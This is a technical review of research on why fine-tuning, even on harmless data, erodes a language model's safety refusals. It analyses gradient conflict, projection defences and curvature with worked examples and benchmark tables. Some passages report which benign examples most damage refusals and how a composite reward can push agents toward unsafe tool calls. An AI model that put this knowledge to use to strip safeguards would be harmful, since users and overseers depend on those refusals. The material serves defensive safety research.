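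Their summary figure, the average percentage change from the original model across ten benchmarks, makes the result look clearer than it is. OGPSA raises this average from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. But both original models score below 4% on one benchmark, a set of hard factual questions called SimpleQA, so tiny differences there become large percentage changes. Without SimpleQA, OGPSA falls behind standard training on Llama, 28.6% to 31.4%, and leads only narrowly on Qwen, 48.5% to 47.1%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

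The ablation on how often to recompute the subspace matters for every method that relies on a measured direction, but it used only Qwen2.5-7B and preference pairs.

| When OGPSA recomputes the subspace | Refusals (StrongReject) | Facts (SimpleQA) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.6 | 63.2 |
| Only at the start | 65.1 | 1.5 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 61.9 |
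| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 59.9 |

A subspace computed once gave no protection on the factual questions, while one recomputed every five steps kept the score at its original 3.3. The gradients evidently changed direction during training, as curvature would cause. Frequent updates also improved refusals, which is surprising because the method removes part of the safety gradient. They did not consistently improve instruction-following.

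### AsFT and the difference between two models

SafeGrad and SPF assume that movement perpendicular to the safety gradient is harmless, at least for small steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, seem to find the opposite. They define an alignment direction, and report that movement perpendicular to it quickly destroys safety while movement along it mostly does not. Their method adds a penalty to the task loss,

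λ ‖ΔW − (part of ΔW along the alignment direction)‖²,

where ΔW is the total change in the weights since fine-tuning began.

The alignment direction is the aligned model's weights minus those of the base model, the version from before safety training. It is the overall change that safety training made to the weights, whereas a safety gradient describes how the loss changes around the current weights, so the two can differ. Suppose safety training moved the network in the worked example from (0, −10) to (0, 0), and that by the end the cost no longer depended on the second weight. The alignment direction is then (0, 1), but g_cost is (1, 0). Moving perpendicular to the alignment direction changes only the first weight, which can raise the cost as fast as possible, while moving perpendicular to g_cost changes only the second. AsFT and gradient projection would therefore both favour changes to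 the second weight and restrain changes to the first.

The example shows that the two claims are compatible, but not that real networks resemble it. Neither *AsFT* nor *SafeGrad* reports the angle between the alignment direction and a safety gradient.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model in a given direction before it became unsafe. Llama-2-7B could move 0.129 along the alignment direction and 0.0099 along a harmful direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. The corresponding distances were 0.659 and 0.015 for Qwen-2-7B, and 0.307 and 0.005 for Gemma-2-9B. The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

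This comparison tests one perpendicular direction, which the researchers chose because it was harmful. In a space of billions of weights, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The random directions in the same study had an average cosine of 0.0085, and earlier work that *AsFT* builds on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore doesn't make a change harmful.

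The same arithmetic suggests another explanation for AsFT's success. At a cosine of 0.0006, the part of an update along the alignment direction accounts for less than a millionth of its squared length. The penalty then falls on practically the whole update and works like an ordinary penalty on distance from the original weights. (The published formula could also mean a projection onto the column space of each layer's weight differences. For a square matrix of full rank, that projection leaves the update unchanged and the penalty is zero.)

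AsFT did reduce unsafe answers. When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to classify news on mixtures with up to 20% harmful data, AsFT averaged 4.1% unsafe answers, compared with 21.5% for plain fine-tuning. It was also slightly more accurate. A version that penalised movement along the alignment direction did not reduce unsafe answers, but by the calculation above, that penalty would hardly have restricted the update. The comparison omits a plain distance penalty, which would be the informative baseline.

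A variant of AsFT for cases where the base model is unavailable is closer to gradient projection. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then steers fine-tuning perpendicular to them. Although the paper warns about perpendicular movement, this variant reduced unsafe answers from 14.8% with plain fine-tuning to 9.0% in tests with 10% harmful data and different numbers of examples. Standard AsFT reduced them to 3.2%.

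Other researchers disagree about what the weight difference contains. *LoX* (2025) hypothesises that fine-tuning harms safety by counteracting the largest components of the difference, which would mean the damage runs opposite to the alignment direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) tests projections onto and away from subspaces built from such differences. Its conclusion, stated in the title, counts against methods that rely on a weight difference to isolate safety.

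### Interference in supervised and reinforcement learning

The studies above train on fixed answers. Reinforcement learning may produce less conflict, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one after another, then measured its accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
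|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Supervised training on all four tasks mixed together did improve every score, so the damage came from training in sequence.

To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues compare the inner products of two tasks' gradients. Let S be the score of an answer, meaning the gradient of its log-probability. In supervised training, the expected inner product for tasks i and j is

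E ⟨S_i*, S_j*⟩,

where * marks the given answers. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, samples G answers to each question and gives answer k an advantage A_k, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The gradient is the average of A_k S_k. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, subtracting the group's mean score from every S_k changes nothing. Writing δS_k for what remains, the expected inner product becomes

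E [ (1/G²) Σ_k Σ_l A_{i,k} A_{j,l} ⟨δS_{i,k}, δS_{j,l}⟩ ].

Anything shared by all the answers in a group drops out. Zhu and colleagues then bound the supervised inner product by M_i M_j, where M is the typical length of a score, and the reinforcement-learning inner product by V_i V_j, where V is the typical length of δS. They measured score lengths of about 7 in supervised training and residuals of about 0.01 in reinforcement learning.

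These bounds explain why interference per step is small, but not why the gradients should be nearly perpendicular. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so short gradients interfere little at any angle, but the model also learns little from each step. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove a systematic direction either. If the answers come from the current model, their expected score is already zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. The more important difference is probably that supervised answers come from another source and pull the model toward it.

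The measured angles are more direct evidence. Cosines between tasks were around 0.1 in supervised training, similar in size to those in *SafeGrad*, and around 0.001 in reinforcement learning. Gradients can still conflict in reinforcement learning, since *GUPO* (2026) found negative cosines between the gradients of different questions within a single GRPO batch.

None of the four tasks involved safety. Training could still weaken refusals if the new reward favours compliance. When some answers in a group refuse and others comply, δS retains the difference between them, and the advantages would push the model toward complying.

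### Reinforcement learning for tool-using agents

The question matters most for agents that act through tools such as browsers or databases, since developers often train them by reinforcement learning. *MCPDisCo* (2026) applies projection to agents that use MCP, a common standard for connecting to tools. One reward covers the agent's reasoning and another its actions, and when their gradients conflict, the method projects both, as PCGrad does. According to the paper, this does not guarantee steady improvement with real optimiser steps and noisy gradients. Both rewards belong to the current task, so the method does not protect an earlier task.

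*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also projects gradients during reinforcement learning. Like OGPSA, it gives priority to general abilities, removing from the safety gradient whatever would harm them. No published method appears to do the reverse for a tool-using agent, projecting the gradient of a new task's reward away from a gradient that represents the agent's old refusals.

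*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely with GRPO and a single composite reward. Adding the rewards together resolves any conflict between them at a fixed ratio before the gradient is computed. Suppose completing a task adds 1 to the reward, an unsafe tool call subtracts 0.5, and a refusal scores 0. An agent that completes the task with an unsafe call scores 0.5, so if the other answers in the group are refusals, GRPO makes the unsafe answer more likely.

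## Whether conflict predicts harm in ordinary multi-task training

Researchers studying ordinary multi-task training have compared gradient conflict with later performance much more often than safety researchers have. Conflict might predict the change in a task's loss after one step, the task's loss at the end of training, or its performance on unseen data. The first-order rule guarantees only the first prediction, and only for a small step with exact gradients. Experiments give much weaker support for the other two.

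These experiments measure losses and accuracies, mostly on tasks that the network is still training on, and none measures a safety constraint. Both vectors are gradients of losses, so conflict means a negative cosine between them.

### A single step, tested on unseen images

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. They trained a classifier on one style, either paintings or quick drawings, for 25,000 steps. From that checkpoint they took many separate single steps, each with a different random batch. Each step followed −(g_target + λ g_aux), where g_aux came from four other styles and λ ranged from 0 to 1. They compared validation performance after each step with performance after a step at λ = 0.

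The cosine between g_target and g_aux was only weakly related to the gain or loss, and the harm was sometimes greater when the two gradients were closely aligned. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the four styles with a penalty on large weights and saw a similar pattern. Such a penalty can improve validation performance by reducing overfitting, even when its gradient opposes the target's.

This result is compatible with the first-order rule. Adding the other styles changes the validation loss by about −ηλ ⟨g_val, g_aux⟩, where g_val is the gradient on the validation images. Jiang and colleagues instead measured the cosine between g_aux and g_target, the gradient on a training batch. Suppose g_target is (1, 0.2), g_val is (0.2, 1) and g_aux is (−0.5, 1). The training gradients conflict, with an inner product of −0.3, but ⟨g_val, g_aux⟩ is 0.9, so the extra step helps on the validation images.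 After 25,000 steps on the same training set, g_target and g_val could well differ this much. The same problem arises with a retained safety cost if the stored states differ from those the policy will visit.

The ForkMerge method trains two copies of the network for a while, one on the target task alone and one on all the tasks. It then merges them in whatever proportion does best on validation data, without using the cosine. In a test on indoor scenes, merging too often worked less well. Jiang and colleagues suggest that short intervals capture only short-term effects and can miss harmful updates. Any measurement at a single step has the same weakness.

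### Counting conflicts during training

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks on the plain average of the task losses and recorded the share of task pairs whose gradients conflicted in each pass through the data. On the 40 face attributes of CelebA, a high share usually meant a poor model, as in early training. At lower levels, the share had little relation to performance. Conflicts often became more frequent toward the end of training, while the loss kept falling. The pattern was the same with PCGrad.

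One likely reason for the late rise is that the systematic part of each gradient shrinks as the loss falls, leaving mostly sampling noise, and two random directions conflict half the time. Counting conflicts also gives a cosine of −0.001 the same weight as one of −0.9 and ignores the gradients' lengths.

The number of conflicts depended heavily on training settings. On Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes with several tasks, the variance in the share of conflicts was about nine times as large across learning rates as across the network sizes tested. But network size did affect how much the tasks gained or lost from joint training.

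Conflict was more informative for comparing tasks. On DomainNet, the quick drawings stood out from the other five styles in both their conflicts and their results under joint training. Jiang and colleagues had used the same style as their example of a task that joint training harms at every value of λ. Conflict averaged over a long run may therefore identify a bad pairing, even if it reveals little about any particular step.

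Royer and colleagues conclude that measuring and correcting conflicts at every step may be unnecessary. Like the Meta-World results, this conclusion applies to average performance on tasks that train together, where later batches can repair damage from earlier ones. Neither applies to a safety cost retained from earlier training.

In one language-model experiment, lower gradient conflict accompanied worse results. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, trained T5 on a set of language-understanding tasks, with and without a short prompt naming the task. Without the prompt, the gradients conflicted slightly less toward the end of training, but the model did worse on all nine scores. It had to guess the task from the text alone, and guessing wrong does not necessarily make gradients conflict.

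### Giving conflicting layers to separate tasks

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RECON*, asked whether gradient surgery makes conflicts less frequent. They trained a network on images that each combined a handwritten digit with an item of clothing, one task for each, and counted cosines below −0.01 as severe conflicts. Their own method, Recon, works as follows:

1. Train the shared network for a while and compute the cosine between the tasks' gradients separately for each layer.
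2. Count how often each layer's cosine falls below a threshold.
3. Give each task its own copy of the layers with the highest counts.
4. Train the modified network from scratch, with or without surgery.

The table gives the share of severe conflicts in the layers that remained shared, and the accuracy on the two tasks.

| Training method | Severe conflicts, all layers shared | Accuracy | Severe conflicts with Recon | Accuracy |
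|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 12.6% | 97.4 / 88.8 | 3.8% | 98.1 / 89.3 |
| PCGrad | 12.1% | 97.4 / 88.7 | 3.5% | 98.3 / 89.8 |
| CAGrad | 12.6% | 97.5 / 88.9 | 3.1% | 98.3 / 89.7 |
| MGDA | 11.6% | 95.2 / 89.5 | 2.6% | 98.3 / 89.3 |

Gradient surgery hardly changed how often severe conflicts occurred, while Recon made them less frequent by more than two thirds after separating only 1.4% of the shared weights. The benefit was larger on street scenes, where Recon reduced joint training's relative error in estimating depth from 116 to 43, compared with 30 for a separate network. The model grew from 95 to 108 megabytes.

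Surgery can work even if it has little effect on the conflict count, because it limits the damage from a conflict in the current step and need not prevent the next conflict. In the worked example, the gradients stay constant, so the conflict before projection is the same at every step, but the projected steps never raise the old cost.

A control experiment shows that reducing conflicts is not enough to improve performance. When Shi and colleagues separated a random selection of weights instead, severe conflicts under joint training fell by 40%. But with both PCGrad and CAGrad, all three random selections gave lower accuracy on the second task than the fully shared network. The randomly separated networks were larger than Recon's, so Recon's advantage does not come from extra weights alone. Results were also worse when they counted every negative cosine as a conflict instead of using a stricter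 threshold, and they suggest that some mild conflicts accompany useful shared learning.

If each task in the worked example had its own copy of the first weight, the new task could gain the full 2.5 in reward per step, instead of 1.6 after projection, without raising the old cost. But the network would have to identify the task to use the right copy. Choosing which layers to duplicate also requires gradients from both tasks, so a retained cost would still need old-task data.

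### Early conflict and sharper training paths

The best evidence that conflict affects the course of training comes from *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024). Mueller, Dredze and Andrews split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 small classification tasks and chose three as targets. They trained each target alongside different random sets of other tasks and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients.

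When this cosine was lower, the target's loss was sharper, meaning a small change in the weights could raise it more. The target's gradients also varied more between examples, and its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weights affect the network's predictions, reached higher values early in training. Researchers have linked all three properties to poor performance on unseen data. Yet the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. When the target task was classifying fish, the set of companion tasks with the lowest cosine produced the highest accuracy.

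Part of the link with sharpness may come from the number of tasks. The sum includes the target's own gradient, so the cosine is positive even when the tasks are unrelated. With K perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The random sets ranged from two to twenty tasks, so a low cosine could just mean that the set was large.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that sharpness is a poor guide to performance on unseen data. A network trained on half of a clothing dataset did better when it also trained on the other half, and worse when the other half had random labels. The difference appeared early, when the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value. Sharpness was no worse in either case than when the network trained on the first half alone.

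A sharper loss matters for a retained cost even if it does not affect test accuracy. If old costs behave like these losses, curvature may make the first-order prediction least reliable where conflict is strongest.

### Small cosines and noisy gradients

Most cosines in these studies are close to zero. Jiang and colleagues found that the gradients for different image styles were usually almost perpendicular, and only about 1% of the cosines in Shi and colleagues' joint training fell below −0.03. Values this small are normal in large networks. The cosine between two independent random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights.

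Sampling noise also makes a real conflict look smaller. A gradient from one batch is the true gradient plus an error. If the errors in the two gradients are independent, they leave the inner product unchanged on average but make both vectors longer. Suppose each error has 24 times the squared length of the true gradient. Each measured gradient is then about five times as long as the true one, and a true cosine of −0.6 appears as −0.024.

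Averaging the gradients over 200 batches before computing the cosine would recover about −0.54. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Mueller and colleagues instead averaged the cosines from 200 batches. This makes the average more stable but doesn't remove the distortion that noise causes in each cosine.

The measured cosine can even have the wrong sign. If the errors in the example lie in only 1,000 directions, it varies by about 0.03 around its average of −0.024, so more than a fifth of the batches would show no conflict.

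A weak but steady conflict can do damage over many steps. Suppose each step raises an old cost by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Only 54% of steps then raise the cost, which is close to chance. After 1,000 steps the cost has risen by about 1, give or take 0.3, enough to use up the slack in the worked example. Adding up η ⟨g_new, g_cost⟩ over the run would give a better warning than counting the steps with conflict, because the random errors partly cancel while the steady part accumulates.

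### Gradients from different situations

In some settings, gradient similarity closely tracks how related two tasks are. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules, treating each property as a task. They compared the cosine between two tasks' gradients with the correlation between the tasks' measured values. Across 351 pairs of drug side effects, all recorded for the same 1,427 drugs, these two measures were strongly correlated (r = 0.94).

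They then reduced the overlap, the share of molecules with measurements for both tasks, and agreement fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.70 at half, 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. The text describes this as a test on the side-effect data, but the results cover 66 pairs and start well below 0.94, so they probably come from a different dataset.

Some of the decline occurs because less overlap leaves fewer molecules for estimating the correlation between the tasks, which is the standard of comparison. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this. Some of the agreement at full overlap is probably automatic, because two tasks with similar values on the same molecule tend to produce similar errors, and these errors shape both gradients.

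The cosine also predicted the gain from joint training, with a correlation of 0.71 across 66 pairs of toxicity tests. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, while pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. Some pairs therefore did worse together even though their gradients did not conflict. This is the strongest evidence here that gradient similarity predicts final performance, but it comes from one type of data, and Zhang and Cheng warn that their overlap threshold may differ in other fields.

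The data for a retained cost usually shares no examples with the new task. The old and new frozen lakes have different holes, and a store of harmful requests shares no text with a customer's film reviews. Zhang and Cheng argue that without shared examples, gradients carry no information about how tasks are related, since they may differ only because the data differs.

For a safety limit, however, the difference in data is part of what matters. The first-order rule does not require shared examples, so an accurate inner product can predict harm even when it does not indicate whether the tasks are similar. A cosine near zero would not show that the old cost is safe, and cut-offs such as 0.05 from work on molecules have no clear meaning for that cost.

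### Rare conflicts in language-model training

Conflict seems to be uncommon when language models learn from mixtures of ordinary text. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on six languages and one with 750 million weights on six kinds of English text. The gradients started out similar and became less so during training. The cosine seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing because it rarely had a conflict to remove.

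Every task in these mixtures is next-token prediction, so broad agreement among them is plausible. The experiments also show that lower training loss can accompany worse later performance. On the English texts, mixing the six sources equally gave a lower prediction error than Li and colleagues' adaptive mixture, but the adaptive mixture had higher average accuracy on four sets of questions (47.6% versus 46.4%).

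Rare conflict in pretraining gives little reassurance about refusals, because these models had not yet learned to refuse. A cosine of −0.1 is also a lenient threshold for safety, since Yi and colleagues measured even weaker conflict during fine-tuning that badly damaged a model's refusals.

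## Safety lost after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Harmless data is therefore useful for testing whether gradient conflict causes the damage. If it does, examples that conflict less should weaken refusals less. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

### Random and low-conflict examples

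Guo and colleagues tested three variants of Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The released model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of them. The other two variants had extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, and gave no unsafe answers. The researchers then trained all the weights of each variant on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This took only 25 updates, with five passes through the data in batches of 20.

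They picked the 100 examples either at random or from the low end of one of two rankings. The first ranking compares directions, using the cosine between an example's gradient and the gradient of a set of harmful examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which combines the length of the gradient with the length of the answer and doesn't use direction. The table gives the share of unsafe answers after training.

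| Variant | Random examples | Low by direction | Low by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Examples whose gradient directions showed little conflict did less damage to safety in all three variants. They led to unsafe answers 54% of the time on average, compared with 74% for random examples. The one exception to the pattern, 70.6% against 63.4%, comes from the ranking by length, so it is weak evidence about conflict.

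In their introduction, Guo and colleagues call the damage "comparable" and rule out conflict as the primary cause. They are more careful in their later discussion, where they treat conflict as a factor in how severe the damage is. The table fits this second reading better. A difference of 20 points also indicates a stronger link than most of the multi-task experiments found between gradient similarity and final results.

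More than half the answers were still unsafe after training on low-conflict examples, but this doesn't show that the damage happened without conflict. The examples were low-conflict only relative to the rest of Alpaca, and Guo and colleagues report no cosines, so the examples may still have conflicted with refusal. They also measured similarity to harmful answers only once, before training, and that similarity is only a proxy for g_cost, because much of a harmful answer's gradient may have nothing to do with refusal.

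Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 examples with the highest conflict and write that these did similar damage, but they give no figures. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with harmfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for two smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning, 1.76 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 3.70 after training on 100 high-conflict ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores were 1.24, 2.92 and 3.68. The conflict ranking came from an older model, Llama-2-7B, so conflict apparently carries over between models to some extent.

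Guo and colleagues used two random seeds. Elsewhere in their paper, the same random condition gives 85.7% and 59.6% for the two safety-trained variants instead of 83.0% and 63.4%, which suggests errors of several points. The largest gap, 29 points, is probably too big to be noise, but the exception of 7 points may not be. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives another reason for caution, since across 150 checkpoints from two models and two datasets, every part of the set-up that it varied affected the measured safety, often substantially.

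### A disturbed route to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that the model still detects a harmful request after fine-tuning, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They offer four kinds of evidence.

The first is a measure of sharpness, calculated separately for each block of weights. If g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, averaging the matrix g gᵀ over 100 harmful requests estimates the Fisher information matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the average squared slope in the steepest direction. After training on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer but fell in the middle layers. For a control task, answering science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the final layer.

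This rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. If a model refuses with probability p, the slope of log p with respect to the underlying score is 1 − p. The squared slope is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the measure rises whenever refusals become less likely, whatever the reason. But this doesn't explain why the rise appeared only in the last layers.

The researchers also decoded each layer's internal state as if it were the final layer's. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them, although the evidence is only correlational.

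Guo and colleagues next copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But that state already contains the effects of every earlier layer, and the model computes its next word directly from it, so copying it is close to copying the answer. The result would be near 100% wherever the damage began. Swapping only the final layer's weights would be a better test.

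Finally, refusals were easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers down to zero, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. *Safety at One Shot* similarly found that a single refusal was enough to repair a model. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without changing any weights, lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the variant with the most safety training.

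Gradient conflict is compatible with all of this. It would explain why an update causes the damage that the late-layer account locates in the last few layers. Both accounts are right if harmless examples and refusals need conflicting changes to the same weights in those layers. In that case, a gradient cosine computed over the whole network would mostly miss the conflict.

### Updates that curve into unsafe directions

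Springer and colleagues give a different reason why a measurement before training can miss the damage. They argue that updates can start out perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety and then turn toward those directions, because the new task's gradient changes as the weights change.

Their theory measures damage as the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers on safety data. They assume that the original model, with weights θ*, is already optimal for safety. Damage is then at its minimum when fine-tuning starts, so its gradient is zero, and for a small move Δ it is approximately

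½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher matrix on the safety data. (An appendix replaces the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that the damage is at least this large up to a cubic error.)

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, which corresponds to −g_new, and let ∇g be the matrix that describes how g changes as the weights move. The theory applies under three conditions, which together make up the "alignment instability condition":

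1. F has a small number d of large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε. The d corresponding directions are the sensitive ones.
2. At the start, the part of g that lies in the sensitive directions has a length of at most ε.
3. The path accelerates into the sensitive directions: ‖F^½ P (∇g) g‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto them.

The first theorem states that a move of length δ in the sensitive directions does damage of at least about ½λδ². The second describes how far training goes in those directions. Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous, with time t equal to the number of steps times the step size, and expand the path as

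θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² (∇g) g + an error of order t³.

The second condition means that the first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The third condition means that the second term contributes at least ½γt² after weighting by F^½. Squaring this and halving it gives damage of at least about γ²t⁴/8, so damage grows with the fourth power of training time. If g overlapped with the sensitive directions at the start, damage would grow with t² instead.

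A small example shows the mechanism. Let the network have two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The new reward is x + xy and the old cost is 4y². The gradients are

g_new = (1 + y, x) and g_cost = (0, 8y).

At the start, g_new is (1, 0) and g_cost is zero, so they don't conflict. Training first increases x at a rate of about 1, so x ≈ t. Once x is positive, raising y also raises the reward, and y grows at rate x. So y ≈ t²/2, and the old cost is about 4(t²/2)² = t⁴. The exact solution is y = cosh t − 1, which gives a cost of 0.065 at t = 0.5 and 1.18 at t = 1, about 18 times as much. The example meets all three conditions with ε = 0 and γ² = 8, so the predicted damage, γ²t⁴/8, is also t⁴.

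The general proof is weaker than the example suggests. The lower bound on damage subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the bound can be negative during the period the law describes. The example avoids this problem only because its cost has no cubic term.

A slightly different cost is a counterexample to Springer and colleagues' claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable". Changing 4y² to 4(y − x²/2)² keeps the cost's value, gradient and curvature at the start, so the three conditions still hold. But the safe region is now a curved valley that bends the same way as the training path, so the cost grows only as about t⁸/16 and reaches 0.09 at t = 1 instead of 1.18. An appendix to the paper covers sensitive directions that rotate. There the law also requires the acceleration to outweigh the rotation, a condition the curved valley doesn't meet.

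The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every block of weights. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix averaged over 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions, though refusals also resemble one another more than science answers do.

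Springer and colleagues then computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the total change in weights. When all weights were trainable, incorrect medical advice and risky financial advice produced higher scores and greater harmfulness than ordinary data. The score did not clearly separate the high-conflict Alpaca examples from ordinary data, even though those examples did as much harm as the bad advice. It also showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the weight change, which is known only after fine-tuning.

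None of the experiments measured damage over time, so the fourth-power law is untested. Springer and colleagues also did not measure the acceleration (∇g) g, which they consider too computationally demanding. The acceleration is the rate at which the gradient changes along a short step, so comparing the gradients before and after the step should give at least a rough estimate.

### Whether projection can stop the drift

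Springer and colleagues conclude that first-order defences, including projections and gradient filters, are "fundamentally insufficient". The two-weight example allows a direct check of this claim. The table shows ten steps of size 0.1 with different defences, first for the cost 4y² and then for the curved valley. The third and fourth defences reuse each measured g_cost until the next measurement.

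| Defence | Reward, with cost 4y² | Cost 4y² | Cost 4(y − x²/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Project, with g_cost measured once at the start | 1.65 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Project, with g_cost measured every five steps | 1.17 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Project, with g_cost measured every step | 1.02 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Remove the direction of greatest initial curvature | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

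A single early measurement of g_cost is useless here because the gradient is zero, so the projection removes nothing. Measuring it at every step, as SafeGrad does with its alignment gradient, stops the drift almost at once. With the cost 4y², there is no conflict in the first two steps, which bring y to 0.01. From the third step on, the projection removes all movement in y.

The last row is closer to the null-space methods that Springer and colleagues criticise, which find the sensitive directions once and keep updates out of them. This works perfectly for the cost 4y². Their theorem describes training without projection, and its third condition fails if the sensitive part of every update is removed, because the path can't accelerate into those directions. But the sensitive directions can rotate. In the curved valley, holding y at zero drives the network into the valley wall, and the cost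 ends ten times as high as with no defence.

Springer and colleagues note, in a remark on their second condition, that curvature makes a projection fail unless the projection is updated as the directions change. Their argument therefore applies to methods that measure the directions only once, not to first-order methods in general. The OGPSA ablation is consistent with this, since the subspace protected the model's factual accuracy only when it was regularly recomputed.

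Evidence also comes from real models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They compared plain training with A-GEM, which measures a reference gradient at every step, here on a set of safety examples. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to AdvBench's direct harmful requests.

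| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Better training settings | A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3 | 49.0% | 18.3% | 4.6% |

On Llama-2-7B, mixing safety examples into the training data without projection left 4.8% of answers unsafe, so projection seems to improve safety beyond what the extra data does. But projection also lowered the model's score for following instructions from 4.5 to 3.8 out of 10, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it handled well from 80% to 68%. A-GEM also helped less against disguised harmful requests, reducing unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 43.9%.

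In practice, noise would delay the detection of a conflict, because g_cost is short near a minimum. But the cost 4y² equals ‖g_cost‖²/16, so if noise hides any gradient shorter than 0.8, the projection starts to work when the cost is only 0.04. If the cost curved more sharply, it would be even lower at the same gradient length.

Springer and colleagues assume that the old cost starts at its minimum, which is plausible for a model that refuses every harmful request. A robot policy held at a cost limit is usually not at a minimum, because it could lower its cost further by giving up reward. Its g_cost is then nonzero from the start. If g_new conflicts with g_cost, the cost rises in proportion to t, as in the first worked example, and an early measurement can detect the problem. Curvature would dominate only if g_new were almost perpendicular to g_cost.

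### Training settings and gradient size

Kim and colleagues got the results in the middle column of the table by changing only the learning rate, batch size and similar settings. They used smaller steps and larger batches, and trained for more passes to compensate. For Llama-2-7B on Dolly, the score for following instructions rose from 4.5 to 4.9. On Alpaca, unsafe answers fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the instruction-following score dropped slightly.

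If first-order conflict were the only cause, smaller steps would not help, because a hundred steps of 0.01 along a constant gradient raise the old cost as much as ten steps of 0.1. Errors from curvature and sampling noise grow with the square of the step size, so they add up to only a tenth as much over the hundred smaller steps. The benefit of gentler training therefore suggests that much of the damage came from such errors, provided that both runs moved the weights equally far. But the distances may have differed, and Kim and colleagues found more unsafe answers in models whose weights had moved farther from the original.

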